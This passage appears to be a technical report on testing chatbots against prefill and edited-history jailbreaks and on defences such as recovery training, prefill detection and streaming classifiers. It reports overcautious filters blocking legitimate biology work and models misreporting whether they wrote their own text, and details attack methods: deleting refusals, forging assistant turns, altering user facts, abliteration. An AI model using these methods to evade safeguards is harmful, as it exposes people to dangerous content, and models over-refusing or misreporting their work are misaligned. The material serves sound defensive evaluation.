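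Someone who can't edit the model's messages can still paste a made-up conversation into one of their own messages. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that pasting worked less well than presenting the same material as separate turns. Testers should try both, because users can paste text in every chat app.

### Changing the facts behind a safety decision

A user can also change a model's answer by editing what they told it about themselves or their situation. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) measured this with ordinary requests that were safe or unsafe depending on something the user had said earlier. In one case, a driver wants to use a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and the vehicle is 2.26 metres high in one version of the conversation and 2.00 metres high in the other.

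The team made 60 such pairs. In each pair, they changed one earlier user message and kept the final request, the images and the model's earlier replies the same. Four models answered both versions in three separate runs, giving 180 answers per model for each version. A judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, classified each answer as supporting the user's plan, intervening to stop or change it, or asking for more information.

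| Model | Supported the plan when the risk was present | Supported it when the risk was gone | Interventions that turned into approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% | 119 of 144 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 126 of 174 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% | 117 of 168 |
| Kimi-K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% | 130 of 157 |

Across the four models, 492 of 643 interventions (77%) changed to approval once the risk was gone. This is correct, since a two-metre vehicle fits in the garage and a model would be wrong to keep telling the driver to stay out. A model made an error when it supported a dangerous plan or kept objecting to a safe one. Opus 5.5 supported the fewest dangerous plans, but it was also the judge.

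The experiment shows how much a safety decision depends on a truthful history. The model can't measure the vehicle, so if the driver changes its height in the conversation from 2.26 to 2.00 to get a different answer, the model's advice fits the edited conversation but is wrong for the real garage. Signed history wouldn't prevent this if the driver had typed the false height in the first place. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) makes the general point that checking a stored conversation can show that it is unchanged, but not that it is true.

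Editing their own messages makes it easier for users to find a lie that works and harder for the model to detect it, though they could have told the same lie from the start. If the driver corrects the height in a new message, both figures remain in the conversation and the model can ask which is right. If the driver edits the original message instead, the model sees only the new figure. Someone who admits that they want to poison a neighbour can delete the admission after the model refuses and ask again as a worried parent. They can also change one detail at a time until they find the one that caused the refusal.

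### A test procedure

The tester first needs to find out what an edit changes. One way is to tell the model a harmless detail, such as a dog's name, then edit the message to change the name and ask the model for it. If the model gives the old name, the product has kept it somewhere the edit doesn't reach, perhaps in a summary or a memory feature. The tester should repeat this for every kind of message that users can edit and check whether the product deletes or keeps the messages that follow the edited one.

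#### Deleted refusals

For each forbidden request, the tester compares three versions of the same conversation: one before any refusal, one with a refusal left in, and one after a user has deleted the refusal with the product's edit command. The first and third should give the same failure rate. If they differ, the product is keeping some record of the refusal.

Comparing the second and third situations shows how much deletion helps an attacker. A tester needs about 200 independent conversations in each situation to reliably tell an acceptance rate of 20% from one of 10%. Spreading these over many requests is better than repeating a few, because Jordan found that the effect varied much more between questions than between repeats of the same question.

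A new chat is not a good substitute for the conversation before the refusal. In Jordan's main experiment, answering one harmless question first made all nine models less likely to comply with the next request, by about 18 points on average.

The tester then simulates users who work through several steps and return to the last accepted reply after each refusal. The simulated users should sometimes go back further, in case that reply is a dead end. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating one good strategy with randomly varied wording eventually worked about as well as using a list of different strategies, so the simulation may not need a large library of attacks.

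#### Altered user facts

The *DailySafe* design works well for requests whose answer should depend on the facts. The tester writes pairs of conversations that differ in one user message, then counts both unsafe approvals and unwarranted objections, because counting only unsafe approvals would reward a model that objects to everything.

Requests that a model should refuse from everyone need a different rule. If no profession, permission or purpose could justify giving out a recipe for a mass-casualty weapon, the model has failed if any edit to the user's story gets it to provide one. For these requests, the tester should try many versions of the story and apply the target to the version with the highest failure rate.

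Where the product allows it, the tester should edit the user's message both with and without the model's old replies. An old reply might contain the original fact or a warning about it, which would make the edit easier to detect. Deng and colleagues used neutral acknowledgements as the earlier replies in half of their pairs. The edit still raised approval by 57 to 66 percentage points.

#### Altered model turns

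The tester invents two versions of an earlier assistant reply, one that agrees to help and a neutral one of similar length, and compares their effects. Without the neutral version, the tester can't easily tell whether the agreement mattered or any earlier exchange would have had the same effect. A third version puts the agreeing text in a user message, which shows how much of the effect comes from the assistant label. The tester should sample the same number of responses for each version.

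A product that accepts long histories needs testing with more than one invented reply. Hughes and colleagues needed far fewer attempts after adding 100 invented exchanges, so the tester should add more until the failure rate stops rising or the history reaches the product's limit. The tester should also include replies that the model really wrote, regenerating until an unusually helpful one appears. Some models may notice text they didn't write. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) investigated this by asking models whether anyone had tampered with their earlier turns.

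The test should continue the conversation for several turns after the edit. In the experiments on false facts, in most of the Gemini and GLM conversations where the model returned to the truth, it later accepted the false claim again. A single correct reply or refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model has recovered.

#### Tool results and summaries

An agent is a model that can act through tools, such as by searching the web, running a program or sending a payment. Its history contains the results of those actions, and many agents replace older parts of a long history with a summary. Anyone who can change a result or a summary can change the agent's record of what happened. For example, if someone adds a false user approval for a payment to the summary, the agent may send the payment without asking.

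The tester should put the same false information in a stored reply, a tool result, a summary and a new instruction, testing each separately. The results can differ greatly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite almost never accepted a claim from its own earlier reply, but accepted it in most replies when it appeared as a search result. The score should depend on what the agent does, because an agent can write a sensible warning about a payment and make it anyway.

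If the product checks for tampering, the test should cover that check too. Giovanny and colleagues ran 3,249 sessions with various defences. A check on the stored history caught all 126 changes for each model and raised no false alarms, but it wasn't designed to catch false information arriving through a new message or document. When the team split a false claim into pieces that each looked harmless, none of the checks flagged it. The team also cites an attack on agents' memory that succeeded 77% of the time with six such pieces and 44% with two, so a test should also try splitting a claim into more than two pieces.

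The test should also include honest edits, because people edit conversations to correct mistakes and remove clutter, and developers shorten histories to save money. In the same study, defences that looked for suspicious wording flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions, which would make an editing feature almost unusable.

### Counting attempts across branches

Each edit creates a new branch, and the screen usually shows only one branch at a time. Suppose a user gets through step one on the second try, step two on the sixth, step three on the third and step four on the ninth. The finished conversation shows four questions and four answers, but the user drew 20 samples, and the attempt budget has to include all of them.

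Every reply the model generates while the user is trying to get the forbidden answer counts towards N. That includes refusals, replies the user later deleted, and harmless early replies that helped set up the final request. Copying the conversation into a new chat doesn't reset the count. An invented reply doesn't count, because the model didn't generate it, but the tester should still record it, since it can change p for every reply that follows.

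The q/N target works even for a user who studies each reply before choosing the next branch, as long as the target holds in every context the user can reach. But in the four-step example, the final step fails 20% of the time, so the product misses any reasonable target even though the user succeeds in only one fresh conversation in 625.

Nobody can test every context, so it is more practical to simulate determined users. As with plain regeneration, a 1% tolerance calls for about 300 of them. Each simulated user can divide the full budget of N samples between branches as they like, and their whole campaign counts as one trial, however many branches it has.

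Published results for multi-turn attacks depend heavily on these budgets. Zhang and colleagues treated four moves separately (continuing to the next turn, retrying a turn, going back to an earlier one and stopping) and ran five attacks on the 159 HarmBench requests. They first allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model, then repeated the attacks with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no going back to restart. Against GPT-5, the success rate of Chain of Attack, which backtracks repeatedly, fell from 81% to 46%. The rate for Crescendo, which gradually leads the conversation towards the forbidden subject, stayed at about 24%. The study tightened all the limits at once, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the ability to go back.

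Requiring three judges to agree made an even bigger difference, cutting Chain of Attack's success rate from 81% to 21%. Partial answers are common in long conversations, and judges disagree about when they add up to a success. With editing, those parts may also be on different branches. A judge who reads only the final branch would miss a useful answer that the user copied before deleting it, so the test log has to keep every branch. *Mutable Transcripts* (2026) suggests version histories and views that highlight changes as safeguards for editable chats. The same records would let a provider count a real user's attempts.

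## Training a model to recover from text it did not write

A developer who wants to keep prefill or editable history can try to make the model less easily led by text the user writes in its turns. Recovery training teaches a model to stop once an answer has turned harmful, no matter who wrote the beginning. Some researchers have also asked whether a model can notice that someone else wrote part of its side of the conversation. Recovery training has the better results so far, but the tests are too small, and most of the results too weak, to support a target such as 1 in 100,000.

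### Building the training examples

Ordinary safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, so the model sees few answers that start badly and then stop. Qi and colleagues supplied the missing examples in their 2024 paper on safety training that acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply:

1. Take a harmful request, a harmful answer to it and a refusal.
2. Cut the harmful answer after k tokens and put the refusal straight after the cut, even in the middle of a sentence.
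3. Train the model to give the refusal a high probability at that point.
4. Mix in harmless requests, each with the answer the model gave before this training, so that it keeps its other abilities.

The training minimises this quantity, called the loss:

α × E[−log π(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + (1 − α) × E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

Here x is the harmful request, h₁ to hₖ are the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and r is the refusal. The harmless request and its answer are x′ and y′. π is the probability that the model gives to a text, E is an average over the examples, and α sets the balance between the two parts. An example adds 6.9 to the first average's total if the model gives the refusal a probability of 1 in 1,000, but only 0.1 if the probability is 90%. The harmful tokens are used only as context, because training the model to predict them would teach it to write harmful openings.

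Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2 and used 256 harmful examples. They set k to zero half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise to a random number from 1 to 100. They applied the method to Llama 2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training. They then tested the model by prefilling its replies with the openings of harmful answers, and used GPT-4 to judge the results.

| Tokens prefilled | Success before recovery training | Success after |
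|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

If every request had the average success rate of 2.8%, a user with a five-token prefill would need about 36 tries on average instead of two or three. That is a large improvement from 256 training examples, but the rate is still 2,800 times a target of 1 in 100,000.

The training also helped against users who can't prefill. One attack in the study samples answers under varied settings until one starts without a refusal. The training cut this attack's success rate from 54.9% to 11.3% on one set of requests and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another. A developer may therefore want recovery training for a product whose only risky feature is a regenerate button.

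The trained model became slightly less useful. In a standard comparison on ordinary requests, its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. That comparison doesn't involve prefills, so it could miss a new tendency to abandon harmless ones. The harmless answers in the training data teach the model to continue its own text, but not an opening in a customer's style. A tester should put customers' usual openings, such as a JSON bracket or a character's first line, in front of harmless answers and compare how often the model breaks off before and after training. If a service handles a million prefilled requests a day, abandoning an extra 1% of them means 10,000 more failures a day for honest customers.

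### How deep the protection goes

The training examples contained at most 100 tokens of harmful text, and an attacker can write more. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with this kind of recovery training on 500-token prefills. It refused 47% to 61% of the time across four sets of requests. The original model refused at most 1.3% of the time, so the training still helped, but much less than it does on short prefills. The team counted refusals by looking for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so some replies not counted as refusals may have been harmless.

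Larger commercial models had the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, refused less than a quarter of the time after a 100-token prefill.

Later training can also remove most of the protection. When Zhang and colleagues gave the recovery-trained Gemma 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions, its refusal rate after a 100-token prefill fell from 90% to 10%. Qi's team had found that their recovery-trained Llama lost less safety than the original Llama when they trained both on harmless data, so the damage varies between models and tests. A provider that lets customers fine-tune a model has to repeat the prefill test on each customer's version.

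Results vary just as much between models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model so that blocking one internal route to a refusal leaves others working. The method wasn't designed to resist prefill attacks, but it lowered their average success rate across five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. On Llama 3 8B the rate after training was still between 83.5% and 87.5%, so the other four models averaged about 6%.

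Ordinary safety training without a method of this kind still gives little protection against prefills. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026), prefills raised the average attack success rate against a conventionally trained Gemma 2 2B by 59 percentage points, to 65%. The paper's alternative trains the model to adopt a safe role instead of relying on refusal phrases, and it limited the increase on most of the models tested.

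### Refusing at any point in an answer

One way to remove the limit on depth is to check the answer while the model is writing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* does this without changing the model's parameters. It relies on the label that normally marks the start of an assistant's message, because models refuse most reliably just after it. At intervals, the software makes a temporary copy of the unfinished conversation, adds the label after the text written so far and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the real answer. On Gemma 2 9B, this raised the refusal rate after a 500-token prefill to between 79% and 94%.

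A faster version uses a small classifier on the model's internal activations at the inserted label to detect whether the answer has become harmful, without waiting for the model to write anything. It stopped 99.7% to 100% of the same prefilled answers, and its false alarm rate on eight sets of harmless questions ranged from zero to 1.8%. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, while a separate safety model takes nearly 500 to read a 10,000-token answer.

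This method has the best prefill result of those here, but it works only where the provider runs the software. The user may also see some harmful text before the next check. Even a perfect score on the 520 AdvBench requests would show only that the average failure rate is probably below 1 in 173.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to build a safety check into the model, starting in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They split the training documents into short segments and added a label after each one marking it safe or unsafe. The trained model writes the same labels as it answers and stops after an unsafe one.

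The most exact measurement of the effect comes from an artificial world of invented drugs and outcomes. Models trained on data with the harmful passages removed still answered 30.6% of harmful questions after a prefill. Models trained with safety labels answered only 7.6% and were slightly more accurate on safe questions. One of the prefills was a forged "safe" label, an obvious attack. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with labels on real web text also resisted prefills better than the models trained without them.

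The method is expensive because a developer must label the pretraining data and train the model from scratch. Adding the labels only in later training is cheaper, but that version recognised 80% of unsafe responses instead of 91%. The protection also depends on the provider's cooperation. When the team simulated users who controlled both fine-tuning and the software that runs the model, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning rose from 7% to 79.5%.

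### Recovering from bad reasoning

For models that reason before they answer, developers can place the misleading text in the reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) does this during reinforcement learning, in which a model's answers are scored. The inserted reasoning argues for helping with harmful requests and for needlessly refusing harmless ones. The model scores well only if it overrides the inserted reasoning in both cases, so the training directly discourages a habit of refusing whenever it meets text it didn't write.

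*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same idea in half of its training data. For harmful requests, it starts from one fixed sentence and has a small model write the next 100 tokens. It then tests the trained model on prefills made the same way. A good score shows that the model can handle that kind of prefill, but an attacker can write a different kind.

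Some of the best training material comes from the model's own mistakes. *Self-ReSET* (2026) trains models to recover when their own reasoning has become unsafe, and measures how often they then give a safe answer. On two sets of jailbreaks, the trained models recovered substantially more often than the originals. This matters when a user regenerates until the model makes a bad start and then continues from there. But if the product displays the reasoning, the user can see the unsafe part before the model recovers.

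The same difficulty affects models that learn to delete their own text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) used 128,000 generated question-and-answer pairs to teach models to replace a harmful passage and continue. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model state how many of the preceding tokens to remove, which is quicker than rewriting the passage. If the app shows words as they arrive, the user can copy the passage before it disappears. To prevent this, the provider would have to hold back each part of the answer long enough for the model to delete it.

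### What happens when the attack changes

Developers of open-weight models have a harder task because an attacker can alter the model itself. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two defences against harmful fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM. TAR simulates such fine-tuning during training and teaches the model to keep refusing afterwards. SEAM trains the model so that harmful fine-tuning damages its general abilities.

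The researchers didn't fine-tune anything. They tried a single generic prefill and a technique called abliteration, which finds a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and edits the model's parameters to remove it. These are the success rates on AdvBench for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Defence | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training only | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
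| SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |

The ICML 2026 version of *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* reports that failure rates rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%. Nearly all of that rise came from abliteration. Prefill alone added at most nine percentage points on the 8-billion-parameter model, although it took a smaller SEAM model from 3% to 20%. The starting figure of under 10% also doesn't hold for TAR, which failed on 29% of HarmBench requests without an attack.

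The headline range is therefore weak evidence about a hosted product, whose users can't edit the parameters. The prefill results do apply there, but they come from one unsophisticated opening. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) found that three easily written prefills, counted together, improved on the usual single opening by up to 38%. They succeeded on 22% of requests for Gemma 7B, 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B. According to the paper, no published test was known to have tried a varied set of prefills against defences built into a model's parameters.

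The abliteration figures also depend on the number of attempts. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 settings on the 8-billion-parameter model and counted a request as broken if any of them worked. Against SEAM on AdvBench, a setting chosen at random succeeded on 4% of requests, while one chosen after testing on other requests succeeded on 84%. A defence that usually stops an attacker who picks a setting at random can therefore still fail on the first attempt by one who has tested settings beforehand. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for TAR on HarmBench, 33% in one table and 77% in another, for what it describes as the same full search.

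Anyone who claims that a model is "robust to prefill" should state which openings they tested, how long the openings were, how many attempts they made at each request and whether the training included similar openings. It is worth keeping a few kinds of opening out of the training and using them only in the test. For an open-weight model, the test should also include edits to the parameters, since an attacker will make those edits if that is easier than prefilling.

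Claims about robustness should also include the training's side effects. TAR reduced the model's score on a broad knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%, a loss few customers would accept. Kuo and colleagues also tried training a small Gemma model to resist abliteration. This lowered the success rate of their prefill from 20% to 5%, but the share of harmless requests the model refused rose from zero to 11%. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three common training methods on three models and found none that spread refusal widely through the model while keeping its general abilities and allowing small corrections to its safety behaviour.

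### Noticing that someone else wrote the text

Recovery training teaches a model to react to harmful content. A model might also react when it recognises that it wouldn't have written an earlier message or the start of its answer. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a June 2026 study involving the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether models can recognise this.

The researchers tested models on trivial preferences, such as choosing between indie games and blockbusters, because a model might reject a harmful prefill for being harmful without noticing who wrote it. They wrote 1,527 questions, asked each one in seven ways, and kept those on which a model always made the same choice. They then inserted text supporting the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of its text had come from someone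 else, and checked separately whether it had gone back to its usual choice.

Claude Opus 4.5 noticed 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. The study required at least 327 usable questions per model, but no false alarms in 327 trials would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 1%. That rate would be a nuisance in a product that blocked every conversation the model flagged.

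Across all the models, there was almost no correlation between noticing foreign text and resisting it. When the researchers prefilled the start of an answer, Opus 4.5 identified the text as foreign but followed it anyway in 28% of trials. When they inserted an earlier reply, it returned to its own preference without identifying the insertion in 28% of trials. An unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether a model noticed the text, while an unfamiliar opinion mainly affected whether it resisted.

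How often models notice altered text also depends on what they are asked. With the most helpful questioning, Opus 4.5 noticed 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. But when the researchers only asked models to continue an altered conversation, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were the only ones to mention the alteration unprompted, and they did so rarely. A warning before the conversation made models notice and resist alterations more often, but also made them disown more text that they had written.

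### Why a model's own report is weak evidence

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) prefilled ten open-weight models' answers to harmful requests, then asked each model whether it had meant to say that. When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models said they had intended the answer 25.3% of the time on average.

That means they disowned about three quarters of the prefilled answers, compared with 9% to 35% for Opus 4.5, but the two studies measured different things. A model may disown a harmful answer because it is harmful, without recognising that someone else began it. When Nguyen and colleagues used harmless prefills instead, two Qwen models that had seemed good at recognising prefills no longer treated prefilled and ordinary answers differently. Disabling the models' refusal mechanism also removed nearly all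 of the difference on harmful answers.

A low claim rate can also mislead because a model that disowns every answer would score perfectly. The study therefore compares claim rates for prefilled and ordinary answers. Qwen3-14B distinguished them best, claiming 12.7% of the prefilled answers and about 87% of its ordinary ones. The smallest models claimed both at similar rates, or claimed prefilled answers more often. Wording also mattered: when asked instead whether anyone had tampered with their response, three of the Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not someone had.

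Training the models to report more accurately improved their answers to the original question, but it also made the prefill attack succeed more often on most of them, by as much as 28.6 percentage points on Gemma 3 27B. The researchers suggest this is because the same parameters produce both the report and the harmful continuation, so changing one also changes the other. Even an accurate report would arrive after the user had read the answer. The researchers recommend screening the output with an independent system.

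### Comparing the remedies with a target

Suppose the worst permitted prefill succeeds half the time, and a model refuses whenever it notices one. If the model notices 35% of prefills, the failure rate falls only to 32.5%. If it notices 95%, the rate falls to 2.5%, but a user with ten tries still has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. To reach a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the model would have to miss no more than one prefill in 50,000. These figures depend on the model always refusing when it notices a prefill, which the preference study contradicts.

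An attacker can also make prefills harder to notice by imitating the model's own style, which reduced detection in the preference study. If a user instead regenerates until the model writes a useful opening, there is no prefill to detect. Recovery training can still work in that case, because it depends on what the text contains. It also suits honest customers better than detection does, since they want the model to continue text it didn't write.

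Recovery training is therefore the better use of effort, but it mostly just slows an attack if the user can delete each refusal and continue from the last useful sentence. In the earlier example of a 20-sentence answer, a model that stopped itself in half of the tries produced the whole answer after about 40 tries. If training raised that share to 95%, the whole answer would take about 400 tries, which a script could make in an hour or so.

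### When the model notices the test

A model's awareness of prefills can also distort the tests developers use to set these numbers. Suppose a tester's prefills are so clumsy that the model notices 88% of them and refuses. It fails on half of the rest, so the tester measures a failure rate of 6%. An attacker whose prefills look natural would succeed 50% of the time.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that when Opus 4.5 was given records in which an AI agent had already started misbehaving, it said 88% of them weren't its own. The study had no genuine records of Opus 4.5 misbehaving for comparison, so some of these denials may come from a habit of disowning bad behaviour. But a developer who used such records to test whether the model would continue the misbehaviour could overestimate how well it behaves when it believes the history is its own.

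Some clues that a model hadn't written a message came from the test software. One program had added hidden formatting tags to another model's messages, and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it hadn't written the text. Removing them changed how often it denied writing the messages. In a set of coding tasks, Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work, so its answers were poor evidence of who had written anything.

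Testers can reduce the distortion by reading the raw text that reaches the model and removing anything a real user's request wouldn't contain. They should also compare how often the model fails on openings it didn't write before and after those openings are rewritten in its own style. If it fails more often on the rewritten versions, it was probably detecting that the originals weren't its own. Testers should ask about tampering only after the model has finished the answer under test, because an earlier warning changes how it responds. The judge should score detection separately from refusal, since a model can flag that it didn't write the opening and then supply the rest of the recipe.

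## What filters, usage limits and account closures add

Training alone rarely gets a model's failure rate down to the target of 1 in 100,000 when the user can write part of the answer. But the target applies to what reaches the user, so output filters, usage limits and account closures can each provide part of the remaining reduction.

### Multiplying two error rates

Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer once in 1,000 samples and a filter misses one in 100 of those answers. If the two errors are independent, a forbidden answer gets through once in 100,000 samples. A user with 1,000 attempts then has about a 1% chance of success, compared with 63% without the filter.

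The combined rate is p × m, where m is the chance that the filter misses a failure the model has produced for this request in this context. An average of m over many requests can be badly misleading. A filter might catch every failure on 99 forbidden subjects and none on the hundredth, because its developers left that subject out of the training data. It would miss one failure in 100 on average. But a user who wants the hundredth subject would meet the same gap on every redraw, and would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, the same as with no filter.

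Other gaps in the filter depend on the form of the answer. Suppose the model fails once in 1,000 attempts, the filter misses one unusual style, and the model uses that style in 1 of every 100 failures. A user who can only regenerate will then get a failure past the filter about once in 100,000 attempts. If an edited history or a prefill forces that style, the rate rises to 1 in 1,000 or higher. Testers therefore have to measure the filter with the product's editing features switched on.

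The model and the filter can also make the same mistake, for instance when a dangerous request looks like homework. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied whether different filters make the same mistakes. They used three filters to score about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get weapons information. Two filters were separate language models, and the third was a probe, a small calculation on the internal activations of the model it protects. The probe's scores agreed less with a separate model's than the two separate models' scores agreed with each other, and averaging the probe with one separate model stopped more attacks than averaging the two separate models. So it seems better to combine filters that work in different ways. The experiment doesn't show how a filter's misses relate to the model's own failures to refuse,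 which is what the multiplication depends on.

Testing the model and the filter separately doesn't save samples if the failures used to test the filter must come from the model itself. Drawing 3,000 clean samples would support a model failure rate below 1 in 1,000, and a filter that caught 300 failures out of 300 probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. But a model that fails once in 1,000 samples needs about 300,000 samples to produce 300 failures, as many as a direct test of the whole system. Testers can get failures faster from a copy of the model without refusal training, but those may be easier to catch than the rare ones that the real model produces.

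### Checking the answer while the user reads it

A prefill can get around a refusal that depends on the opening words, but a filter that checks the rest of the answer can still catch the recipe. If the worst prefill makes the model comply half the time and the filter misses one failure in 100, a forbidden answer gets through once in 200 samples. A user with ten tries then has a 5% chance of success, compared with 99.9% without the filter. Even so, to meet a target of 1 in 100,000 samples with that prefill, the filter could miss only one failure in 50,000.

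A filter also needs the question as input, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own. Anthropic's earlier system had one filter for the user's message and another for the answer alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation so far. This makes the filter more accurate, but an invented history could cause errors in the filter as well as the model.

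Most chat apps stream an answer, showing each word as the model writes it. A filter that checks only the finished text can block all of it, but the user sees nothing until the check is done. Anthropic's exchange classifier checks the text in batches as the model writes, and the provider cuts the answer off if the classifier flags it. If that happens at token 600 of an 800-token answer, the user has already seen three quarters of it, and regenerating the answer may show them a different three quarters. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the filter flagged it at any point, and they acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed. A tester should score the text that reached the screen before the block, combined across redraws.

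The probe is also designed not to react too early. The team trained it on averages over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't block a legitimate answer, and didn't penalise it for classifying the harmless beginning of a harmful answer as harmless. Both choices reduce false alarms, but the filter usually reacts only after some harmful text exists. The provider can hold back the latest tokens until the filter has checked them, as with models that delete their own text. If a single line would give away the secret, the provider should finish the check before showing anything.

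### Constitutional classifiers and their false alarms

Anthropic calls these filters constitutional classifiers because their developers train them on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming (attempts to break a system so that its developer can fix it) but refused too many harmless requests. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that an updated version, tested on 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's own chat app, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the computation needed per answer by 23.7%.

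Cunningham and colleagues compared that design with three later ones:

| System | Computing cost of the filters, relative to the first row | Serious breaks found per million red-team queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for message and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
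| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious break was an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. The counts behind these rates are small: 13, two, five and one. If the exchange classifier had the same rate as the first system, its testers would have expected about four breaks, and they would have found two or fewer about a fifth of the time by chance. The last system had one serious break in an estimated 1,736 hours of attack, and nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Nobody in the third system's reward programme found such an attack either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

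These rates can't be used as m, because they measure how often queries lead to the discovery of an attack. An attack that takes 198,000 queries to find may work on most attempts afterwards.

Most of the drop in refusal rate that the paper reports, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% for its final system, didn't come from the new design. The paper's own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it. The new design mainly reduced the amount of computation needed.

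The saving comes from using two stages. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first stage can raise more false alarms because it sends suspicious exchanges to the second stage instead of refusing them. In the final system, the first-stage probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic. A harmful answer escapes if either stage lets it through, so the miss rates roughly add rather than multiply. If each stage misses one in 200, together they miss about one in 100.

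### The filters on Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. When a filter flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. Opus 4.8 therefore has to meet the robustness target too, at least for any harm that a weaker model can cause.

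Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a test in which an automated attacker tried to get each model to complete short hacking tasks. The attacker had 400 turns and could go back to an earlier point or start again whenever a filter blocked it, much like a user with an edit button. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic considers the 5% a minor weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. An attacker could do better on those simple tasks with Opus 4.8 anyway. The filters matter most for attacks that need Fable 5's greater skill.

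In a public competition, participants made about 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 with similar filters. They had two successes on single tasks and found no universal jailbreak. A private competition against Fable 5 itself received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful. Anthropic notes that the participants had no API access and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, so the results are weak evidence about someone who can automate attempts or edit earlier messages.

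Testers at the UK AI Security Institute got further. Within a few hours, they had a jailbreak that produced answers to single questions about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get the whole task. Anthropic says it expects the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Because that claim is in terms of time and skill, a buyer would have to convert it into a number of attempts before comparing it with a target.

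Fable 5's false alarms were much more noticeable than those of earlier filters. At launch, Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That can't be compared directly with 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries and the 5% figure includes requests that Anthropic meant to block. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". The filter at first blocked almost everything in biology. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained filter that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model.

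Much of this over-blocking was deliberate. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter reaches only content in that margin. Counting every such case as a failure would overstate the danger, so testers should report the miss rate for seriously harmful answers separately.

Fable 5.1 followed in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), it was about as robust as Fable 5 in a revised version of the rewinding test, with 400 calls and notice of every block. Its filters also raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on it without getting a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions its testers did get a working attack, but only after a weaker model had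 supplied critical parts. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well unaided. The sessions still show why a provider needs to look at what one user collects over many requests, since most of the requests to Fable 5.1 were acceptable on their own.

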